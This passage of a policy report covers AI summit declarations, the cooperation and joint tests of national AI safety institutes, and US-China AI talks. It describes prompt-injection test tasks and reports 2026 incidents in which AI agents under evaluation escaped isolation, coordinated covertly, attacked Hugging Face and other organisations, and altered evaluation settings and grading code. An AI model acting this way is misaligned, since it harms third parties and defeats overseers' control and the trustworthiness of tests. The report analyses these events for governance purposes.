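The US government gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) recounts press reports which suggested that American officials had objected to the wording, which was said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". The best evidence of the administration's thinking is Vice-President JD Vance's speech in Paris on 11 February.

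Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies. As evidence, he said that small firms had to pay endless compliance costs under the EU's data protection rules or risk huge fines, and that some had blocked European users. He urged other governments to follow America's example and warned them against "tightening the screws" on US technology companies. He added that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Washington Times (2025).

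Vance's point about established companies is a fair objection to rules that cost a start-up as much as they cost Google. It is a much weaker objection to rules for frontier AI, since the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models and California's law mainly affect developers that can afford very large training runs. His European examples concerned privacy and online content, not severe risks from AI, and the Paris statement would not have regulated anyone.

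The statement did clash with Vance's speech over energy. Its signatories wanted AI to be sustainable, while Vance complained that America's friends were "chasing reliable power out of their nations". He also warned against working with authoritarian governments on AI, and China was among the signatories.

A spokesman for the prime minister said Britain had not signed because the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. He denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Lord Vallance, a minister, gave Parliament the same reasons two weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated them in a letter that July,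 adding that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Britain's criticism was accurate, because the statement is vague about governance and barely covers security. Britain also signed the sustainability agreement, which suggests it did not share Washington's reported dislike of that word. The two governments' stated complaints were almost opposite, since Vance thought summits focused too much on danger and Britain thought this one focused too little on it.

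But Britain did not apply the same test a year later, when it endorsed the New Delhi declaration. That text recognises the importance of security in AI systems but does not mention national security or global governance. The United States endorsed it as well. The two countries have made the same choice on every main text of the series, which makes Britain's official explanation less convincing, though it does not prove that London follows Washington. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, criticised the Paris refusal the same day in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Britain had started the series to get the great powers to agree on risks, but China and the EU signed the Paris statement without it.

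### New Delhi wins back all four

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 focused on sharing the benefits of AI. The government organised the work around seven themes, which it called chakras: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many participants hoped the summit would help middle powers gain influence, so that a few American and Chinese companies would not keep most of the benefits. Fortune called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

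The New Delhi declaration was published late on 21 February, a day after most people had expected it, and 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. Three days later the number was 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). One official list, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. It also includes the United States, China, the EU and Britain, which had not all endorsed the same summit text since Bletchley.

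They could agree partly because the declaration requires little of them. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. A section called "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks. It also recognises the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt. The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" do not appear in the declaration.

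India's text also omits "sustainable" and "inclusive", words that Washington had reportedly objected to in Paris. It refers instead to energy efficiency and to benefits "shared by humanity". This may have made it easier for the Trump administration to sign, though nobody has shown that India changed the wording for that reason.

Ministers from Singapore and Malaysia discussed frontier safety with the heads of the OECD and of the World Bank's digital work at a side event in New Delhi. AI Safety Connect, a group that holds meetings at the summits and the UN General Assembly, organised the event. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, thought common reporting of AI incidents could grow into an international response centre. Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister, compared AI with aviation,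 where authorities set the minimum distance between planes only after extensive research and testing. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, wanted the leading laboratories to slow down. The summit's declaration included none of these ideas.

### Was safety pushed aside?

The summits' names changed from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. The main texts changed in a similar way, except Seoul's. The table counts countries on the official lists, leaving out organisations and later additions.

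| Text | Countries | Which of the four powers endorsed it | Closest it comes to naming a severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | All four | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 | United States, EU, Britain | A reference to the companies' commitments on frontier AI |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 | United States, EU, Britain | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |
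| Paris Statement, 2025 | 58 | China, EU | Risks to "information integrity" |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 87 | All four | "potential security aspects" |

After the Paris summit, Wilhelm (2025) wrote in *AI Policy Corner* that its emphasis on benefits over risks left the goals of the Seoul summit in doubt. The New Delhi summit gave more reason for that doubt. Since Bletchley, the United States and China have not both endorsed any summit text that names a severe risk, although the models are now far more capable.

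Donald Trump's return to office explains only part of the change. France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" by May 2024, when the Seoul Declaration mentioned it, months before Trump won the election that November. The EU's member states approved the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, five days before Vance spoke, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The statement's thin paragraph on safety was therefore not a last-minute response to his speech. The summits also changed because France and India wanted them to be about other subjects.

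Defenders of the wider agenda can point to the growing number of signatories. Senegal, Cambodia and Djibouti, which had not been at Bletchley, signed in Paris. Such countries have good reason to care more about access to AI than about laboratories they will never regulate. In Paris the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", according to the United Nations. Capacity matters for safety too. At the side event in New Delhi, Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that standards achieve nothing if a country has no agency to enforce them, and Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted richer countries and companies to help poorer ones build safety into their systems from the start.

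These are good reasons to add development to the agenda, but not to drop severe risks from it. Ministers at Seoul covered both in the same statement, discussing skills, small businesses and the digital divide as well as models that help to make biological weapons. The attendance figures also make the later summits look better by comparison than they should. Only 28 countries attended Bletchley because Britain deliberately kept it small, not because the rest of the world refused to talk about catastrophe.

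A wider agenda also did not reliably persuade China and the United States to sign. China signed neither text in Seoul, and the United States did not sign in Paris. Both signed in New Delhi, which has some value because they could take up severe risks again at a forum they both still attend. But if the two countries are in a trust dilemma, each needs evidence that the other fears the same outcome, and a declaration that omits severe risks provides none.

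### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, separately from the UN's AI dialogue in the same city. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The word "safe" has therefore returned to the official language, but it describes only the use of AI. The Seoul ministers had also covered design and development, because a company might lose control of a model, or thieves might steal it, before any customer has used it.

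The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to prepare the summit. She has experience persuading many governments to fund shared science, but not persuading rivals to accept limits. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda. Switzerland will first consult governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, so advocates of frontier safety still have time to press for its return to the agenda. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

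## Do national AI safety institutes work together across borders?

After the Seoul summit, governments stopped naming severe risks in their summit declarations, but the institutes they had founded to test AI models carried on. The institutes readily share methods, but sharing access to the strongest unreleased models is harder because most belong to American companies. In September 2026, the US government asked two of these companies to withhold their new models from British testers.

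### What an institute does

To test a closed model, an institute first makes an agreement with the developer. The developer lets testers query the model before release, sometimes without its usual safeguards so that they can measure everything it can do. Testers ask it about pathogens and explosives, give it hacking tasks on a simulated network, and look for prompts that get past its safeguards. They tell the developer privately about any weaknesses, brief their own government, and publish some of the results.

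*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. It cannot make a company hand over a model, postpone a release or fix what the testers find, and it does not certify models as safe. It is not asking for such powers either. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers developers expertise and says the institute does not want to impose requirements on them.

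### The British and American institutes

Britain set up its institute first and gave it more money. In 2023 Sunak's government gave £100 million to a taskforce on frontier AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. In June 2025 ministers set aside up to £240 million for the institute over the following years. The American institute opened in early 2024 with about $10 million for its first year. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that writes standards but does not regulate. Neither institute had the power to make a company give it access to a model.

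The American and British AI safety institutes signed a partnership in April 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute early access to their models. Late that year, the two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies before release.

Both bodies changed their names in 2025. In February Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Those two subjects fall outside this report's definition of AI safety, so the change had little effect on the institute's work on frontier AI.

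The American change in June went further. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre, CAISI, would still test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it would also look for backdoors in foreign models and guard American companies against foreign rules it considered burdensome. That last task makes CAISI an awkward partner for the EU office that enforces such rules.

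In 2026 NIST also dropped "Safety Institute" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations and shifted the group's focus to innovation and adoption. CAISI's newest name, which includes "Super Intelligence", follows a change in terminology across the federal government. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

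### The European and Chinese counterparts

The EU's AI Office is both a tester and a regulator. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. Companies may talk more freely to an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation, because it cannot fine them, but they can also stop cooperating.

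China has no single equivalent of a national AI safety institute. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Chinese research bodies presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing organisations that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Foreign scientists can talk to the association, but the internet regulator still conducts the official reviews of Chinese chatbots. A foreign institute that wanted to compare test results would therefore have to deal with a regulator that has different powers and mostly looks for different risks.

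### A network without China

The institutes' international network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All of them except Kenya had planned at Bletchley to test models together, along with Germany and Italy, which are not members of the network.

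China was not a founding member of the network and has not joined since. China's AI safety association did not exist when the network began, which may explain the country's absence from the first meeting but not from later ones. Chinese experts therefore have no part in the network's tests, even though Chinese developers make the leading open-weight models.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name by then, and a name about measurement probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network.

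### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint testing exercises, meant mainly to find out how much results depend on the testers' methods.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who ran the main tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks | Britain, Singapore, United States | Much better scores in English than in Yoruba or Swahili |
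| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, plus cyber tests | Singapore; Britain for cyber | Safeguards slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against users who try to trick the model |
| July 2025 | AI agents in nine languages, plus cyber tests | Singapore; Britain for cyber | Automated judges and people disagreed on 15% to 41% of results, depending on the judge |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the second exercise. The institutes took about 700 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions, and translated most of them into nine languages. Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on the prompts. A third model then classified each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the classifications.

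Human reviewers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. In Kiswahili, the gap between them reached 31 percentage points in some categories. On privacy, one model scored about 14 points lower in English than in its best other language. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

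The automated judge often accepted such answers because of the warning. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Both figures exceed the 11-point average gap between the two models, so an institute relying on the judge alone could have ranked the models in the wrong order.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. Canada's testers translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts about misuse no longer tested misuse. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers rather than to marking errors. Repeated runs in English and Japanese also gave fairly consistent results.

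The third exercise was harder to score because the models could act. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks of sensitive information. In one type, a user asks an agent to do something harmless, such as read a file, but the file contains an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes only if it does what the user asked and ignores the instruction completely, so refusing the harmless request also counts as a failure. The tools were simulated, so no money could move, which made the test safer but less realistic.

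The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) links this to how the work was divided. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. India, where most speakers of Hindi and Telugu live, is not a member. The people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring tools, though Adan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the records whether this arrangement caused the errors.

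Differences in how countries test AI models create practical problems for diplomacy. Suppose two governments agreed to hold back any model that helped with fraud in more than a tenth of test cases. They would first have to agree on which languages to test in, who or what judges the responses, how many attempts to allow and whose law defines fraud. Otherwise, each could choose the test conditions that gave the result it preferred.

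### The Mythos evaluation and the guidance that followed

AISI's best-known test was its April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a tester who tries once will probably see a failure, while an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulation had no defenders watching the network, so it did not show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company.

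Other governments wanted to learn from the test. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested in working with us" (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She named France, Germany and Canada as partners and promised guidance on evaluation in July. In June, Germany's National Security Council decided to found its own institute. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026), Wählisch links the wider German interest to a debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's banks.

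The network's guidance for outside evaluators, its first such document, appeared on time. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July, when the network met in Seoul. The guidance explains how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's best performance, keep logs and find faults. It covers how to measure a skill, but governments still have to decide what level of skill is too high.

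Members had agreed on some of these principles in San Diego, including clear aims, repeatable methods and attention to different languages. But the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes what evaluators should publish among the open questions. Canada's institute has since proposed that evaluators disclose their aims and methods but withhold data on weapons and hacking, and details of how they bypassed safeguards.

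### The International AI Safety Report

The tests produce evidence about particular models, but governments at Bletchley also wanted a shared account of the science, and Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The countries invited to that summit, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, can each nominate someone to an advisory panel. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025, the panel is meant to advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings at home.

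The writers, not the panel, have the final say over the report. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary line by line. Leaving the decision to the writers makes the report quicker to produce and harder to weaken, but also easier for a government to disown. Where experts disagree, the report sets out the competing views and the evidence for each. For example, some experts think a catastrophe from loss of control is implausible, while others think it is likely enough to prepare for now. The report does not recommend policies.

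The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, concluded that models had improved quickly, especially in mathematics, programming and autonomous work, but still failed at some simple tasks. It also found that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and it favoured several layers of safeguards because any single one can fail. An annual report is too slow to warn governments about a particular model, and some of this one's judgements about the limits of AI were out of date when Mythos appeared two months later.

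More than 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including China, the EU and Britain. The United States had supported the first full edition in January 2025 but declined to endorse this one. The network includes the United States but not China, so neither it nor the report gives the two powers a common body of evidence.

### When politics interrupts the testing

American and British testers have kept working together under Trump, and jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3. But the United States took no part in the network's third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise as of October 2026. Since the summer of 2025, the network has published guidance and essays instead of joint results, while AI models have become much more dangerous.

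A more serious interruption came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

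An official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The aim is sensible, because a model that finds flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet repaired them. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software and need the same head start. Britain also could not simply rely on the American tests because, according to Fortune (2026), only participating companies would see the framework behind them.

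The administration backed down after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on 12 October that developers could again give Britain early access to their models. The quick reversal suggests that the partnership had defenders in Washington. But it came with no published guarantee, so the next request could last longer.

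Shared tools have proved more durable than shared access to models. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, use Inspect, AISI's free and open software for running evaluations. Partners that have installed it can keep using it even if a government withholds access to a model during a dispute.

Testers can also interrupt the work themselves. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The agents had internet access because real attackers would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran. It resumed most testing around the end of September. A country has good reason to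 ask about such precautions before it lends a model to a foreign institute.

### Do institutes depend on the companies they test?

National AI safety institutes do work together across borders on closed models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories and that only legislation could change this. An institute that expects to need access to a laboratory's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. AISI also has other close ties to the laboratories. Its staff include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

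The institutes have some answers to this. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't lose a client when they write a negative report, as a commercial auditor might. People who have built frontier models are also most likely to know where to look for faults. Companies benefit too, because skilled testers find weaknesses for them at public expense. And no developer can stop an institute from testing open-weight models, which are growing in number.

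Adan and colleagues define an independent evaluator more strictly, as one that can judge and publish without undue influence, run and repeat its own tests, and keep doing so over time. AISI clearly meets the second condition, because it ran models in all three joint exercises. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it meets the first, because they do not see its unpublished results. It fails the third for closed models, as the 17 days in the autumn showed.

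That interruption began with a government, which makes the usual remedy, legislation, more complicated. A British law could require a company to submit any model it sells in Britain, which would help if the company were reluctant. But if the US government forbade the company to comply, it would have to choose between breaking American rules and leaving the British market, which is much smaller than the American one.

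## Can the United States and China agree on AI risks directly?

The United States and China have no testing network or scientific report that both support, so they have to settle most issues by talking directly. They have held talks on and off since November 2023 and reached three understandings: people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, each government should warn the other of serious AI incidents, and a human should take part in any major military operation. None of these limits what AI companies can build, and all leave basic questions open.

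### The talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. The Chinese account listed an AI dialogue among several areas of cooperation without stating its purpose. Xi also agreed to restore the military contacts that Beijing had cut off in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

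Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no project.

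The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's, with support from the agencies that deal with AI. Geopolitechs infers from this difference that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing wanted to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had once done. If so, the meeting itself gave Beijing much of what it wanted.

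In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks, but it did not take place before Biden left office. China wanted to discuss the chip controls, and the United States had no intention of trading them for promises about safety. After Trump returned, his administration was at first lukewarm about a safety dialogue, and its negotiations with China on AI were mostly about chips and computing power.

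The leaders agreed on more than their officials did. After Biden and Xi's last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries had formally confirmed the principle at that level.

The promise was easy to make, since neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. It also covers only the decision itself. If an AI system misread satellite data and reported an incoming attack, a president with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, but it would be based on a false report.

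### Why the talks resumed in 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, gave both governments a new reason to talk. When Trump visited Beijing the following month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He wanted a protocol of good practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. This was a sensible place to start, because neither government gains if a criminal gang obtains one.

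Trump was less sure. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to introduce them "when we are competing with each other". In the same answer he said that "we want to have some guardrails".

On 19 May China's Foreign Ministry said the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between governments on AI, but the White House had not formally announced one. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) describes a similar difference in the two sides' accounts of the summit. Washington advertised deals, while Beijing advertised a doctrine of stability. Liu calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". The two governments were at odds over AI at the time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier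 AI from American companies.

Over the summer, AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

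Other developers had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations the same month, according to the German Marshall Fund. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also went beyond the intended scope of safety evaluations, as did agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing.

These incidents gave the two governments a reason for talks that Mythos had not. Mythos was dangerous because somebody might misuse it, whereas nobody had ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face. A company under attack cannot easily tell whether the attacker is an AI agent that has escaped from a test or a foreign intelligence service. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, Beijing might have blamed Washington. A Chinese model was also on the list, so China could not treat the problem as purely American.

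Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that the safeguards of closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to use them against the attack. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the team used an open Chinese model instead.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic affairs, in New York on 20 September. According to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue was now in place and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work. In Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the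 Chinese side described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", almost the same words as after Geneva.

China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, although diplomats had held one in Geneva two years earlier. The label reflects a change in participants, with economic officials replacing diplomats and security advisers. The Chinese account described the AI exchange as part of trade consultations. Bessent and He have the authority to make deals, but they discuss AI safety alongside tariffs, farm exports and rare earths, so either side could delay progress on it to win concessions on another issue.

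Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. On 22 September, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, before his summit with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

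The summit nevertheless confirmed both the dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
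| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement does not use the term. Trump prefers it as a name for AI, so the difference may be harmless. But if an official applied the researchers' stricter sense of "superintelligence" to the channel, not even the attack on Hugging Face would be eligible for discussion.

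The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The report called the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement "light on details". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, thought the emphasis on working-level and military contacts showed an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' friendship.

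### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This was more ambitious than an emergency line and would bring the two countries' testing methods into the same discussion, which the institutes' network cannot do while China is outside it.

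Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new measures covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Renting can get around ordinary export controls because a company in Beijing can train a model on chips in another country without importing any. Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed". Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced one China could buy under licence. Bessent said few Chinese orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chips.

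Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). They agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In a sentence on AI in Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to step up contacts and coordination, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as a joint commitment.

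#### Human involvement in military action

Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Xinhua's sentence on AI does not mention armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

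Bessent's two versions would have very different effects. Suppose an officer approves a drone attack in the morning and software then picks each target without asking anyone. The attack would satisfy the narrower rule, because a human launched it, but might break the broader one. Nobody has defined a "major" operation or said whether the term includes a cyberattack. The understanding goes beyond the 2024 nuclear statement, since it covers conventional weapons. It may not require much change from the American armed forces, whose policy already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

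The understanding also would not have covered the summer's incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a company, and no armed force had launched them.

#### "Minimum guardrails"

Some reports went further and announced an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to Trump's interview with NBC, in which he said that both leaders thought it good to have them but had not discussed a definition. BigGo Finance is a weak source for his exact words. It quotes him as saying that China has "limitless demand" for American crops, where Ng has "insatiable appetite", so its version may be a translation of a translation. Xinhua's sentence on AI contains no such phrase. The "minimum guardrails" are best understood as Trump's description of a shared attitude, not as a fourth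 agreement.

#### The missing round

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November, as both governments had said it would. The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised talks. That would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists, because two presidents with an hour to discuss trade, Taiwan, Iran and AI cannot settle how to test a model.

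#### Chips, global rules and a promise about weapons

Trump reached the understanding on military AI in the same week that his government tightened the chip controls and he spoke out against regulation. These positions can be reconciled, because a rule about launching military operations applies to the two armed forces and doesn't restrict American AI companies, whereas global rules might slow those companies down. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

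The combination looks worse from Beijing. According to Roytburg, loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests in September, but he got new restrictions instead. He still met Trump three days later and agreed to the action plan. Beijing cut off military contacts in 2022 in response to Pelosi's visit, so its willingness to keep talking this time is slight evidence that it values the talks for themselves.

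### How an incident channel would have to work

If AI agents escaped from a test at a laboratory in California and started breaking into a cloud company in Hangzhou, the channel would let the United States quickly tell Beijing that the attack was an accident and how to stop it. The two governments would have to settle five things in advance.

1. **The trigger.** They need to decide which incidents require a warning. If the threshold is a number of deaths, it would exclude the attack on Hugging Face. If it is any unexpected behaviour by a model, the receiving office would get so many messages that it might ignore the important one. A workable rule might be to warn whenever an AI system gets out of its developer's control and enters computers in the other country.
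2. **The contact points.** Each side needs an office that answers at any hour, has people who can read the other's language, and can reach both the AI developer and the victim. Bessent and He negotiated the channel, but a finance ministry is not an obvious place to handle a cyberattack at three in the morning.
3. **The content of a warning.** The Hangzhou company would need to know which network addresses the agents were using, what they were looking for, and whether the laboratory had shut them down. It might also need to know which software flaw had let them in. American officials would hesitate over that last item, because Chinese hackers could use the same flaw against any American system that still had it.
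4. **Authentication.** Beijing would have to be sure that the message came from Washington. AI can now imitate the voice of a senior official, so a telephone call is not enough. A forged warning could persuade a company to shut down healthy systems, or to treat a real attack as an accident.
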